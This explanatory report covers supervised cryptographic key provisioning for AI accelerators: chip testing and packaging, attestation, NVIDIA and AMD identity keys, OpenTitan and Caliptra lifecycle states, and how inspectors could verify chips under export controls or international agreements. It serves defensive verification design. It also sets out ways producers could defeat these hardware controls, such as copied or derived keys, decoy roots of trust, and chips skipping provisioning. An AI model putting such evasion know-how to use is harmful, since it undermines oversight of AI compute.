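# Supervised key provisioning during AI chip testing and packaging

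## How AI chips are tested, packaged and given an identity

Supervised key provisioning is a proposed procedure for ensuring that every AI chip leaves the factory with its own cryptographic identity. The identity consists of a secret number inside the chip and a public certificate used to verify it, which together let someone identify the chip remotely. Some chipmakers already install such identities during manufacture, a step called provisioning. Under supervision, an outside inspector would watch the work or audit its records so that no chip leaves without a key, with a key that another chip also has, or with a key that isn't firmly tied to it.

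The difficulty of supervising key provisioning depends on who inspects whom. A chip designer auditing its own contractor has contracts, site access and a shared interest in the result. At the other extreme, a state would inspect chips that a rival state's firms design, make and test themselves. Nobody appears to have published an account of such an inspection being carried out. However, firms have built up an industrial practice for commercial reasons, and there is a small policy literature on what governments could do with the keys.

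### From finished wafer to shipped accelerator

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the large amount of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The best known are the data-center graphics processing units (GPUs) of NVIDIA and AMD, two American firms that design chips but don't own wafer factories. For their leading products, they buy wafers from TSMC, a foundry in Taiwan.

A finished wafer is a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across that holds a grid of identical dies. A die is one chip's piece of silicon, before or after it is cut from the wafer. Accelerator dies are close to the largest that lithography machines can print. The die in NVIDIA's H100 is about 814 square millimetres, so roughly sixty fit on a wafer, and some of those will not work.

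Wafer probe, also known as wafer sort, identifies which dies on a wafer work. A machine lowers a card of fine needles onto a die's contacts, supplies power and feeds in test patterns for which the tester has the correct answers. This is normally the first time the die runs. The tester marks each position on the wafer as good or bad. It can also write to the die's fuses, which are on-chip memory whose bits can each be written only once and which the factory can then lock. Manufacturers use fuses to replace broken memory rows with spare ones and to switch off faulty cores. They often also use fuses to store a device identifier, a non-secret number that encodes the die's lot, wafer and position.

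A saw or laser then cuts the wafer into separate dies, a step called dicing. Until then, each die's position on the wafer identifies it. Afterwards the dies are loose and nearly identical, and only the fuses and the tray records connect each one with its test results.

Packaging turns the good dies into a component that fits on a circuit board. NVIDIA's H100 combines the GPU and 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in a single package. AMD's MI350 has a more intricate design. According to Electronic Design's *AMD Announces Next-Gen GPUs and Software for AI*, its compute silicon sits on two base dies, next to eight stacks of memory, and the package uses CoWoS-S, a TSMC method that mounts dies side by side on a slab of silicon wiring. One accelerator can therefore hold more than ten pieces or stacks of silicon, from different wafers and different companies. A key in one of them identifies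 the others only while they remain in the same package.

The packaged chip then goes into a socket for final test, which checks it at working speed and controlled temperatures and determines the grade at which the designer can sell it. Many producers add burn-in, which applies raised heat and voltage so that chips prone to early failure fail during testing. In system-level test, the last step, the chip sits on a board similar to the one it will be used on, boots its firmware and runs real software. This takes longer than running test patterns but catches faults that the patterns miss. It is also a natural point to test whether the chip can prove its identity exactly as it would have to in a data center.

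The work passes through several companies, and the division varies by product.

| Step | Who usually does it | Where the part goes next |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | Foundry | Probe floor, at the foundry or at a test firm |
| Wafer probe | Foundry or specialist test firm | Packaging plant |
| Dicing and packaging | Foundry's packaging arm or an assembly and test firm; memory comes from SK hynix, Samsung or Micron | Test floor, often at another site |
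| Final test and burn-in | Assembly and test firm | System-level test, often in the same building |
| System-level test | Assembly and test firm, or the designer's board maker | Warehouse |
| Shipment | Logistics firm | Board maker, then server maker, then data center |

An assembly and test firm, known in the industry as an OSAT, is a contractor that packages and tests chips. Large ones include ASE and King Yuan in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States. Each handover between companies changes who holds the chips more than who controls them, because the designer typically specifies the tests and decides what the contractor may write into the fuses. A company that fabricates, packages and tests chips itself, as Intel can, has fewer handovers but also fewer outsiders who might notice something odd.

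### Secrets, keys and certificates

A device identifier alone can't prove a chip's identity, because anyone who has read it can repeat it. To prove its identity, the chip needs a secret that it can use without revealing it. An example with small numbers is enough to show how this works.

Suppose the device secret, the random value inside a chip from which its private key comes, is 150. A fixed rule turns the secret into the private key. Let the rule here be "divide by 11 and keep the remainder", which gives 7. To get the public key, raise 2 to the power of 7 and keep the remainder after division by 23: 2⁷ is 128, and the remainder is 13. The private key 7 and the public key 13 together make up the device key. The chip can hand out 13 to anyone. With numbers this small, a few minutes of trial and error lead back from 13 to 7, but at the sizes real chips use nobody knows a practical way back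 on today's computers. (Real chips also replace the remainder rule with a one-way function, and most now work with points on an elliptic curve. The private key is then a number d, and the public key is the point dG that results from adding a fixed point G to itself d times.)

Public key 13 could still belong to any chip, or to a laptop. A device certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given chip, for instance "public key 13 belongs to the die from lot A17, wafer 6, column 4, row 9". The manufacturer signs it with a private key called the endorsement key. In the security modules of PCs and servers, the same term means a key inside each module. Good practice is to keep the manufacturer's signing key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant computer that holds keys and uses them only under set rules. On the factory floor, the tester, a local server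 and the HSM form a provisioning station. The station installs the chip's secret or has the chip generate it, collects the public key and issues the certificate.

To check a chip later, a verifier follows the chain of signatures up to a root key it already trusts. The Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes data-center hardware specifications, describes a simple case in which a device ships with a key pair that its vendor has endorsed. Its specification also lets a separate party issue its own certificate for the same device, so the manufacturer need not be the only signer. In either case, a certificate only records what the signer claims, and its signature will verify even if the claim is false.

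Now the challenge. A verifier wants to know whether the holder of public key 13 is really there.

1. The verifier picks a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it. Say it is 9.
2. The chip picks a random number of its own, say 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16. It mixes 16 with the nonce. In this toy version the mix is a sum with the remainder after division by 11, so 16 + 9 = 25 gives 3.
3. The chip multiplies the mix by its private key and adds its random number: 3 × 7 + 4 = 25, which again leaves 3 after division by 11. It sends back the pair (16, 3).
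4. The verifier repeats the mix, gets 3, and checks that 2³ and 16 × 13³ leave the same remainder after division by 23. Both leave 8.

The check works because 13 stands for 2⁷, so the right-hand side is 2⁴ × (2⁷)³, which is 2 to the power that the chip computed in step 3. The private key never left the chip. An impostor gains nothing by recording the exchange. If the next nonce is 10, the mix becomes 4, and with the old answer the two sides are 8 and 12, so the check fails. This is a small version of a signature scheme devised by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr. Commercial chips mostly use related schemes, with a proper cryptographic hash in place of the sum.

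When the signed message also includes fingerprints of the firmware the chip has loaded, it is an attestation, which a chip uses to prove its identity and the software it runs. A correct answer shows that something holding the private key responded just now. What happened in the factory determines whether that something is the die from lot A17 and whether anything else has the key.

### NVIDIA's identity keys

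NVIDIA's data-center GPUs have had per-chip keys since at least the H100. The fullest official account is Nertney (2023), *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, a company white paper of 25 July 2023. The factory burns a unique 384-bit elliptic-curve private identity key into the fuses of each H100. NVIDIA retains the public key and destroys all copies of the private key during manufacturing. A customer can fetch the certificate from the GPU or from an NVIDIA service, which looks it up by an identifier embedded in every chip. In a developer post from the same early-access period, NVIDIA adds that it keeps the public key to provision the certificate.

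Nertney's phrase about destroying all copies suggests that the key exists outside the chip for at least a moment, perhaps on a factory server, before it goes into the fuses. If the chip generated its own key and never released it, there would be no copies to destroy. The wording may just be imprecise, but if it is accurate, a customer has only NVIDIA's word, and no technical evidence, that no copy survived outside the chip.

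*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 security analysis of NVIDIA's GPUs, sets out the certificates one by one. There are five:

- The attestation certificate covers the key that signs attestation reports. The identity key signs this certificate.
- The device identity certificate covers the identity key in the fuses. NVIDIA's "provisioner" authority signs it, which makes the provisioner's key the endorsement key in this scheme.
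- The provisioner and model certificates connect that authority with the root.
- The root certificate is NVIDIA's own, and signs itself.

The first two come from the GPU and the other three from the driver software. Because an attacker might control the driver, the verifier discards the driver's root certificate and uses a local copy. The GPU derives the attestation key at boot from its fused secret and measurements of specific firmware, so a change in that firmware produces a different key.

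In practice, the procedure closely follows the toy example. Nertney specifies a nonce of at least 128 bits, which the GPU includes in its signed evidence. NVIDIA's attestation service stores each nonce for 24 hours and rejects a second request that uses the same nonce for the same device, at least on the same server. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* counts 64 records in the evidence, each with the hash of a measured component. The verifier compares them with reference values that NVIDIA publishes and checks whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes the online service that provides revocation status in real time.

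*Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, an undated NVIDIA post that was online by July 2026, makes a similar claim about the newer Blackwell generation. It says the B200, B300 and RTX PRO 6000 hold a private signing key that is fused during manufacturing and never exposed to software, firmware or the host system. This claim is about the finished chip and does not establish who could have seen the key on the production line.

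None of these documents identifies the test step, contractor or equipment that puts the key in the chip. Outsiders cannot easily find this out, because the GPU side of the system is proprietary. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* had to reconstruct parts of it from patents, driver code and forum posts, and found that an NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents differ on which internal processor performs attestation.

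The closest description of factory provisioning covers a related product, NVIDIA's switch trays, which are the networking units that link GPUs in a rack. According to NVIDIA documentation last updated on 5 March 2026, the root key belongs to a central company service, and the authority below it is at headquarters. Below that, multiple "provisioning facility" authorities for the manufacturing facilities directly certify each device. So for switch trays, the key that matters most to an inspector belongs to the production site. The word "provisioner" in the GPU chain suggests the same arrangement for GPUs, but a shared word is weak evidence.

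NVIDIA's BlueField-3 network processor receives one device certificate during production and generates two more at every boot, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, whose text dates from before April 2025. The production certificate is stored in write-protected memory. The two generated at boot include hashes of the hardware configuration and firmware.

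### AMD's equivalent

AMD clearly documents a per-chip key for its server CPUs, but its public pages do not document one for its Instinct accelerators. *AMD Key Distribution Service*, an undated IETF wiki page, describes the CPU scheme. AMD certifies a public attestation key for each combination of physical processor and firmware level. Anyone can download the key's certificate and trace it through a product-family certificate to AMD's root certificate. NVIDIA does essentially the same for its GPUs.

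AMD (2026) launched the Instinct MI400 series of accelerators in July 2026 with secure boot, encrypted links between GPUs and unspecified "hardware-based protections". AMD does not mention a per-chip key or certificate in the announcement. Encrypted links need keys, but two chips can agree on a temporary key without either holding a certified identity. On an undated page about confidential AI, AMD argues that protection has to extend from the CPU to accelerators and points to TDISP, an open protocol for admitting a device to a protected virtual machine. A host that uses TDISP authenticates the device first, so an Instinct GPU with full TDISP support would need something like NVIDIA's identity key. It may well have one, since a launch announcement could easily omit details about fuses.

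AMD also sells a different kind of traceability. Its *Why Device Provenance Matters*, undated but online by May 2026, describes a service that takes a device's serial number and returns a signed record of its origin, including the lot, the wafer, the die's position on it and the fab. The service initially covers "AMD silicon components", but the paper does not specify whether these include Instinct. An inspector could use such records to check the number of chips against the number of wafers. However, the records do not authenticate a chip, because the signature covers only the record. If someone puts a copied serial number on another part, the service will return a valid record that describes the original chip.

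### What governments might use the key for

Most of the policy proposals come from work on export controls. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published two of the main papers, *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024) and *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (December 2024). Four uses recur in these proposals, and each needs a reliable way to tell one chip from another.

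A registry would record who owns each data-center chip. The January paper treats ownership tracking as necessary for everything else. Manufacturers already hold pieces of such a registry. NVIDIA can look up a GPU's certificate by its identifier, and AMD can look up a part's origin, but these company records describe devices and don't provide a public record of who owns them.

In a location check, a server in a known place would send a chip a short message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply signed with the chip's key within 10 milliseconds must come from at most 1,500 kilometres away. However, if a smuggler keeps a copy of the key on a computer near the server, that computer can reply while the chip itself is anywhere. In December 2024, country-level location checks were still a proposal, though CNAS considered them ready for immediate implementation.

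With operating licences, a chip would stop or slow down unless it held a current permit issued by the manufacturer or a regulator for that chip alone. If two chips shared a key, one permit would work for both. CNAS notes that some firms already sell licences that let them switch off chip features remotely. In both papers, using licences to enforce export rules on AI accelerators was only a proposal.

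Verified claims about workloads would let an owner prove, for example, how much computation a training run used or which data went into it, without revealing the code. H100 and Blackwell GPUs, already in commercial use, provide a foundation for this by signing reports on their firmware and configuration. Extending this to trustworthy statements about a whole training run was still a proposal when CNAS wrote about it.

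Those labels date from 2024, and vendors and legislators have had two years to act since. The label for location checks, which CNAS thought the easiest to introduce, is the most likely to be out of date by late 2026. The January paper's warning about attackers is less likely to be outdated. Commercial versions of these features are typically not designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the chip in hand, and CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to close that gap.

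## What inspectors would need to establish about each chip

Registries, location checks, operating licences and workload claims all depend on someone being able to identify a chip remotely after its sale and rely on its built-in controls. An inspector on a test floor can't check this directly. Nobody appears to have published a checklist for inspectors, but the proposed uses imply at least six conditions, and a chip can meet most of them and still be useless for inspection.

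| Condition | Matching failure | What the failure would allow | What evidence could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip has a key | Blank chip | Sale and use outside any registry or licence system | The chip can't answer a challenge; more working dies than certificates |
| No other chip has that key | Duplicated key | Two chips run on one licence or one registry entry | Two chips show the same public key; answers arrive from two places at once |
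| Nobody holds a copy | Copied key | A computer answers in the chip's place and signs invented reports | Witnesses and records from the key's creation; almost nothing in the finished chip |
| The certificate names this physical chip | Unbound key | A genuine certificate accompanies the wrong silicon | A challenge over wiring that the inspector controls, plus the identifier in the die's fuses |
| The key controls the governance functions | Unbound key | The chip passes identity checks but ignores licences and limits | A trial run without a valid licence; a review of the design, with images of sampled chips |
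| Test access is closed | Open test port | Someone holding the chip reads its secret or switches off its controls | The lifecycle state in the fuses; attempts to use the port; an account of the unlock codes |

A copied key is the hardest of these to detect. The toy chip with private key 7 behaves the same whether or not a factory server also kept the number 7. Examining the chip afterwards can't show whether a copy exists, so the evidence has to come from when and where the key was created. This is the main reason to supervise key provisioning, even though sampling finished chips would be cheaper.

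A genuine certificate can also belong to a different die from the one being inspected. Suppose an inspector puts a package in a socket, sends a nonce and receives a correct answer for the public key that the certificate assigns to a particular die. The private key may be in that die, in another die in the same package, or in a laptop to which the socket's wiring relays the nonce. Reading the device identifier from the fuses helps only if the producer wrote it honestly, because a producer can write the same identifier into two dies. *EAT Key Attestation* (2026), an early draft at the internet standards body IETF, addresses a related problem in software. If a verifier checks a device's attestation separately from the private key behind its certificate, an attacker can substitute one key for another. The draft proposes tying the two checks together cryptographically.

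Even a unique, uncopied and correctly certified key cannot by itself stop a chip from running. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that operating licences would discourage smuggling, because a diverted chip would be of little use without approval. Licensing has this effect only if the circuit holding the key can stop the processor. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that a chip's root of trust, the part that holds its secrets and supports its other security checks, could be a decoy. The decoy would answer every challenge correctly while the rest of the chip ran without it.

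Test access needs to be closed because anyone, not just the tester, could use the ports that read and set a chip's internal registers. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning*, an undated specification for an open-source root of trust, describes one way to do this. The factory uses four secret codes, called tokens, to move a chip between lifecycle states, which are recorded in its fuses and determine which test and debug functions are open. Chips travel between the probe site and the package test site in a locked state, and they leave test mode before they receive their identity. One token is for chips that customers return with faults, so an inspector would want to know who holds the codes that can reopen a chip, as well as whether its test access is currently closed.

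The number of failures an inspector can tolerate depends on the agreement. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study a proposed processor that would sit beside an AI chip and enforce agreed rules. They estimate that evading limits on AI development would take a large number of compromised devices, while breaking rules on fine-tuning or deployment would take only a few. Getting a powerful model out of the controlled system might take only one. An inspection strict enough to enforce limits on large training runs could therefore still be far too weak to protect a model from theft.

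### Whom commercial provisioning protects

Companies install keys largely to protect themselves from their own suppliers. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, lists manufacturing control among the uses of secure chips. A firm that hires a cheap overseas factory doesn't want it to run an unauthorised "third shift" and sell the extra products. The threat table in *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (Raj, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists the fabrication plant as a potential source of cloned and surplus chips, and testing and recycling facilities as potential sources of reverse engineering and of used chips resold as new. The table doesn't list the designer as an adversary.

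OpenTitan's engineers make a similar division. They don't trust the foundry or the assembly and test firm to keep secrets. On the factory floor they trust only the chip and the local server with its HSM, but the tester, which they don't trust, has to carry messages between the chip and the HSM.

When the chip generates its own secret, it sends out its device identifier and new public key with a tag, a short code computed from both using an authentication key that only the chip and the HSM should be able to derive. The HSM recomputes the tag and signs a certificate only if the two tags match. A dishonest test firm could replace the chip's public key with one whose private half is on a laptop, but it couldn't produce a matching tag.

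With the foundry's help, the test firm could perhaps get a laptop certified as a chip. The foundry made the silicon, so it may know how the chip derives the authentication key. If it shared that knowledge, the test firm could compute a valid tag for the laptop's key, and the HSM would issue the certificate. The IETF's *RFC 9334*, a general architecture for attestation, includes a warning that even a public key needs an intact chain of custody after it leaves the chip, or an attacker may get a certificate for a key that the attacker controls.

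OpenTitan's specification explicitly assumes that the foundry and the test firm do not collude in this way, though its engineers mention that they have considered some mitigations. They keep the details of the authentication function confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much a foundry could learn. The assumption is reasonable for a chip designer with two contractors, because the contractors are separate businesses, each would risk its reputation, and the designer can take its orders elsewhere.

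A producing state can remove all of those restraints. It may direct the designer, the foundry, the test firm and the HSM operator together. It then doesn't need to forge a tag, because it can order the operator to sign. Baker and colleagues say the unusual feature of their subject is that designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users may all work together against the inspector, coordinated by a government. Many of the computer security experts they interviewed said this differs from the threats they normally plan for.

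Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, distinguishes between an honest-but-curious manufacturer, which may try to read a chip's secret but builds the chip as designed, and a malicious one, which may also alter the circuits. A producing state could go further than either, because it may also have had the chip designed to suit its purposes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats this as the default concern about state actors and gives the example of a backdoor added during production. It suggests that the parties evaluate each other's chip designs and test the fabricated chips.

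Full collusion is easiest where every firm answers to the same government. An accelerator designed in California, fabricated in Taiwan and fitted with South Korean memory passes through companies that no single state can easily command, although allied governments might still cooperate. To create similar divisions deliberately, Aarne and Petrie propose that someone other than the manufacturer test each guarantee processor, and that chips from each production line go to different test facilities at random. A producer could then no longer choose who tests a bad chip. But if the producer's state owns or directs every facility, random assignment does not help, and the inspector has to rely on outside equipment and people.

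### Keys when the designer is an adversary

In an appendix, Baker and colleagues discuss what becomes difficult when an inspector can't trust the hardware designer. For key management, they name the problems of generating keys securely and preventing the designer from abusing its usual authority to sign firmware updates.

A chip normally accepts any firmware with the designer's signature. Even if provisioning went perfectly and inspectors watched every chip receive a unique key, the designer could later send out an update that uses those keys to sign false reports about what the chips are doing, and every certificate would still verify.

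The appendix proposes revocation, which means cancelling a signing key so that its signatures no longer count. Baker and colleagues point out that cryptographic systems commonly include this function, so a stolen key need not create a permanent weakness. Revocation is less reliable when the designer is the adversary, because somebody has to notice the abuse first, and the chip then has to apply the cancellation using a process the designer chose. An inspector would have to check before production that the key can be revoked and that the designer alone can't override the revocation.

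They suggest no comparable remedy for insecure key generation, where the designer's position is even stronger. Suppose a chip appears to pick its device secret at random but really computes it from its device identifier and a master number that only the designer knows. The secrets would all look different, and none would ever leave a chip. Inspectors could watch the whole run and find nothing wrong, yet the designer could work out every private key remotely. All the keys would count as copied, even though nobody had copied them in the factory. Concern about such sealed devices goes back at least to *The Dark Side of “Black-Box” Cryptography* (Young and Yung, 1996), whose subtitle asks whether to trust Capstone, an encryption chip sponsored by the US government.

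Encryption doesn't remove the need to trust somebody. RFC 9334 describes a regress in which a factory can use one key to protect another while installing it, but someone must already have installed the protecting key securely, and the same applies to any key that protected that one. A company ends the regress with locked doors and a hardware security module (HSM) bought from a supplier it trusts. If the producer is colluding, the regress has to end at something the inspector supplied or examined closely.

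To rely on a chip's attestations, inspectors would need to confirm that the manufactured hardware matches its claimed design and that the design contains no backdoor. They would also need trustworthy reference values to check the attestations against. A customer who trusts NVIDIA can use the values it publishes, but a hostile designer could publish values that match malicious firmware. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides create the values jointly, by emulating the start-up of a compliant machine on a system that keeps the producer's code private.

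The paper concludes that these difficulties "may be resolvable". This is an early judgement in a working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, and nobody had tested the options it describes against a determined state. The paper also reports that most of the specific research problems it lists were receiving little or no work in early 2025.

### Is provisioning the decisive moment?

Dies are nearly interchangeable until provisioning, after which each one can have its own registry entry, licence and history, and an inspector can hold its owner to account for it. This is one reason to concentrate scarce inspectors on that step. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), an overview of the scheme that Aarne and Petrie develop, envisages monitoring at all relevant fabs and an international database of all powerful AI chips. Such a database needs entries that each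 refer to a single chip. A second, practical reason is that chips pass through a limited number of test floors before they spread out to data centers around the world, and nobody can later recreate the evidence that a key had no copies.

Wafer positions and device identifiers already distinguish many dies before they receive a key. Inspectors could count and track dies from wafer probe onwards without cryptography, as long as they could see the dies or trust the records. The key lets inspectors verify a chip's identity remotely, after it has left the factory and they have lost sight of it.

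The best historical evidence on witnessed provisioning is mixed. It comes from Clipper, an encryption chip for telephones that the US government announced in 1993 and that would let officials with legal authorisation decrypt calls. *Key Escrowing Today*, a September 1994 article by Denning and Smid, describes how each chip received its own key after manufacture and before it went into a product. The chips were programmed in a secure room, at up to about 120 an hour, with officers from two agencies present. The officers supplied some of the random input and witnessed the programming, but were not allowed to program chips themselves. If either officer stepped out, everyone had to leave, and both officers had to be there to reopen the room.

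Clipper therefore shows that people from outside a production line can witness key installation chip by chip, at least at modest volumes. It is a poor model for inspection by a rival, because both agencies belonged to the government that ran the programme. It also aimed for the opposite of one of the six conditions, since the agencies kept a copy of every key, split in two so that neither agency could use it alone.

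The known weakness, found in a prototype, lay in how the chip's functions worked, and closer supervision of the key installation wouldn't have fixed it. The researcher Matt Blaze, working with an early card that contained the related Capstone chip, showed that an application might be able to communicate normally while denying investigators the access that the system was meant to guarantee. Denning and Smid, who were both close to the programme (Smid managed it and Denning was one of its outside reviewers), argued that production cards would have countermeasures. The chip was defunct by 1996, according to Crypto Museum.

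If an AI chip's design contains a hidden function that switches off the licence check, the chip is as ungovernable with properly provisioned keys as without any, and its valid certificate makes it more misleading. The IETF's *SEAT Use Cases* (2026) similarly notes that a compromised computer on a network can still present a valid certificate and pass as trustworthy. Bellemare lists six assumptions behind today's secure processors, and only the third is wholly about the factory keeping the chip's secret. The others concern the design, whether the manufacturer followed it, resistance to later extraction, leaks during computation, and whether anyone can forge attestations. The risk of forgery also depends partly on provisioning, since a manufacturer that knows the attestation key can forge attestations.

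Provisioning is the best opportunity for inspectors to establish that a chip has a key, that the key is unique and that the certificate identifies the right chip. It is also the only opportunity to see whether someone in the factory copies the key. But provisioning alone does not make a chip governable, because the producer decides earlier, in the design, whether the key controls anything, and a signed firmware update can change that later.

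How useful it is to supervise key provisioning also depends on what a chip can do without a key. The producer has a reason to bring every working die to the provisioning station if chips won't run without one. But if they run at full speed anyway, the producer could provision 9,000 chips in front of the inspectors and ship another 1,000 without showing them.

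## Choosing the production step at which the key is installed

A producer can hide working chips from the provisioning station only by taking them off the line before they reach it. Installing keys at wafer probe leaves little opportunity for this, because dies get their keys almost as soon as they first run. If the station is at the end of the line, dies can go missing during dicing, transport and packaging. However, testers still need access to the chip's internal registers at wafer probe, and anyone who can read those registers may be able to read a key installed that early.

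NVIDIA and AMD don't publish the step at which they install keys, but two open-source designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra, document their full sequences. OpenTitan's production chips were entering fabrication by February 2025, according to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025). Caliptra is a root of trust that chipmakers build into a larger chip. It comes from the CHIPS Alliance, an industry group that develops open-source chip designs. Caliptra reuses OpenTitan's lifecycle controller, the circuit that tracks a chip's lifecycle state, so the similarities between the two designs are not independent evidence of good practice.

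### OpenTitan's sequence

OpenTitan spreads the work over two test floors:

1. A new die starts in the RAW state, in which it can do nothing except accept a code that opens test mode.
2. At wafer probe, the tester supplies this code and the die enters TEST_UNLOCKED. Its processor can now run, and its debug and scan functions open. (Scan links a chip's internal registers into long chains so that a tester can shift values in and out.) The tester writes the device identifier and the codes for later steps.
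3. The tester puts the die into TEST_LOCKED, which works like RAW, and the wafer travels to the package test site.
4. The assembly and test firm unlocks the packaged chip, tests it again and records its identifier. Another code moves the chip to PROD, its normal working state, and closes debug and scan.
5. The chip then receives its device secret and certificate. The tester loads the factory firmware, and the chip checks its public key against the certificate.

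The device secret is installed last because a scan chain could shift it out of the chip. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* therefore requires the hardware to reject certain root secrets while the chip is in a test state. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, this protection blocks ordinary software access but not scan, so a malicious tester could bypass it. Such a tester might plant a secret they already know.

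Inspectors could partly check whether the root secret was installed before a chip reached the provisioning station. OpenTitan stores a short digest of the fuses that hold the secret, and the digest stays at zero until the factory locks those fuses. It should be zero when the chip arrives at the station and nonzero when it leaves. However, someone could have written the fuses earlier without locking them, and a nonzero digest doesn't establish that the secret is random or unique.

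Each change of lifecycle state burns fuses, so a chip can't return to an earlier state. A faulty chip can go from PROD to RMA, a state for analysing returned products, but this requires a code unique to that chip. Debug and scan are open again in RMA. The hardware includes the lifecycle state in its key derivation, so a chip in RMA no longer derives the keys it used in PROD.

OpenTitan's documents are less consistent about the identifier. In the provisioning specification, the tester writes the identifier at wafer probe, but OpenTitan's *Testplan* also lists it among the fuses to configure at final test. Inspectors would need to read the test program the factory actually runs.

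### Caliptra's sequence

Caliptra adds a state called Manuf between testing and production. The table compares the two designs.

| OpenTitan state | Caliptra state | What it opens | Device secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAW | Raw | Only the move to test mode | Absent |
| TEST_UNLOCKED | TestUnlocked | Debug and scan | Not yet written |
| TEST_LOCKED | TestLocked | Only a move to another state | Not yet written |
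| None | Manuf | The chip-level debug port, but not scan | Caliptra's factory step writes it here |
| PROD | Prod | Normal software; Caliptra can reopen some debug functions after a signature check | OpenTitan's factory step writes it here |
| PROD_END | ProdEnd | As in PROD, but with no route to RMA | OpenTitan's factory step can also write it here |
| RMA | RMA | Debug and scan | The chip no longer uses it for normal work |
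| SCRAP | Scrap | Nothing, though the state stays readable | Caliptra erases it |

In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, the tester moves the chip from the Raw state to TestUnlocked, tests it and writes the codes for later state changes. The tester then tests the chip again and moves it to Manuf. In that state, the tester writes the device secret and the fingerprints of the keys that may sign firmware. Caliptra then produces a certificate request, which an HSM checks and signs. Finally, the tester moves the chip to Prod. As in OpenTitan, the chip can only move forward through these states.

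The Caliptra guide leaves the choice of production step to the chipmaker. It describes the whole sequence as if it took place at final test, even though the sequence includes wafer-sort tests. The guide is therefore good evidence about the order of operations but not about which factory should carry them out.

The same code takes every chip of a given design out of Raw. The company building Caliptra into its product chooses a random value for the code, and the circuit contains a hash of it. CHIPS Alliance requires each company to choose its own value, but not a separate one for each chip. OpenTitan does the same. The code stops a thief from powering up stolen wafers, but anyone who learns it can unlock every die of that product still in Raw. Because the hash is part of the circuit, replacing the code would presumably require new masks, the stencils used to print the chip.

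The code can also open a Raw chip temporarily. The chip's controller can then run instructions from memory until a reset returns the chip to Raw. A chip that reads as Raw may therefore have already run instructions.

A reading of Prod also doesn't prove that a chip has a key. The lifecycle controller lets a chip go straight from TestUnlocked to Prod, after which it can't go back to Manuf. If the factory writes the device secret only in Manuf, as the guide directs, a chip that skips Manuf will be in the normal production state without a secret. Inspectors would have to challenge the chip to prove it holds the key to detect this.

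In Caliptra's manufacturing state (Manuf), a password can open debug access, though Caliptra first clears its working copy of the device secret. In the production state (Prod), the same access requires a signature. CHIPS Alliance uses the simpler method in Manuf because the chip is still in an authorised firm's facility. That reason would not reassure an inspector in a rival's factory.

The certificate can be signed after the chip leaves the factory. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, by Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, describes an arrangement in which a vendor builds chips for a particular owner and ships them with a device secret but no signed certificate. The owner signs each certificate when the chips arrive. A chip diverted on the way has a key that is not in any registry.

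### Moving locked dies between sites

While an OpenTitan die moves between test floors in the TEST_LOCKED state, it can't run software, and its debug and scan functions are locked. The next tester needs an unlock code to reopen it. The chip designer can use one code for all dies or a different one for each. A leak of a shared code exposes every die in transit, while separate codes require the package test site to read each die's identifier and look up the matching code.

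The codes are 128 bits long, and OpenTitan limits each chip to 24 attempted state changes in total, including failed attempts. It counts each attempt before checking the code, so an attacker can't get an uncounted guess by cutting the power during the check.

The lock protects much less against the firms at either end. According to OpenTitan, each die receives its unlock codes unencrypted, so a dishonest probe firm could record them. In the rival-state case, the producer would have every code anyway.

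Inspectors could still use the lock as a seal. The test states are numbered, and each reopening moves the die to a later one, so if a die leaves wafer probe in TEST_LOCKED0 and arrives at package test in TEST_LOCKED1, someone has opened it in between. A wrong guess leaves the state unchanged but raises the count of attempts, which is also readable. No source describes inspectors using the states this way, and the method would work only if the producer had built the counter honestly.

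### The electronic chip identifier

The identifier written at probe is often an electronic chip identifier (ECID). A tester reads it through the chip's test port, commonly called JTAG (Joint Test Action Group). The main standard for this port is IEEE 1149.1. Its older IDCODE instruction returns the manufacturer, part number and version, which are the same for every chip of one model and version. IEEE (2013) added ECIDCODE, which returns a value used to identify and track an individual chip. This instruction is optional, so a chip can comply with the standard without having an ECID.

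According to an article in IEEE-USA InSight at the time of the revision, the value can include the manufacturing site, the wafer number and the die's position on the wafer, and a tool to read it costs less than $250. C.J. Clark, who chaired the standard's working group, expected the ECID to expose dealers who relabel slow chips as fast ones, because the chip could report its original grade. He compared its use in tracing stolen chips to the serial numbers on banknotes.

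Fuses make an ECID hard to change. If a burnt fuse reads as 1, someone with electrical access could turn 0101 into 0111, but not into 0011, because that would mean restoring a burnt fuse. Cankaya notes in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that an arbitrary change would require opening the package and rebuilding the circuit with a focused ion beam. This could be possible for a single chip but would be very difficult for thousands.

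An ECID can be copied, like a banknote's serial number, so it can't replace a key that answers fresh challenges. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026), a trade association's summary of a talk by Prabhu Jayanna of AMD, similarly distinguishes manufacturing records from cryptographic proof that a device is authentic.

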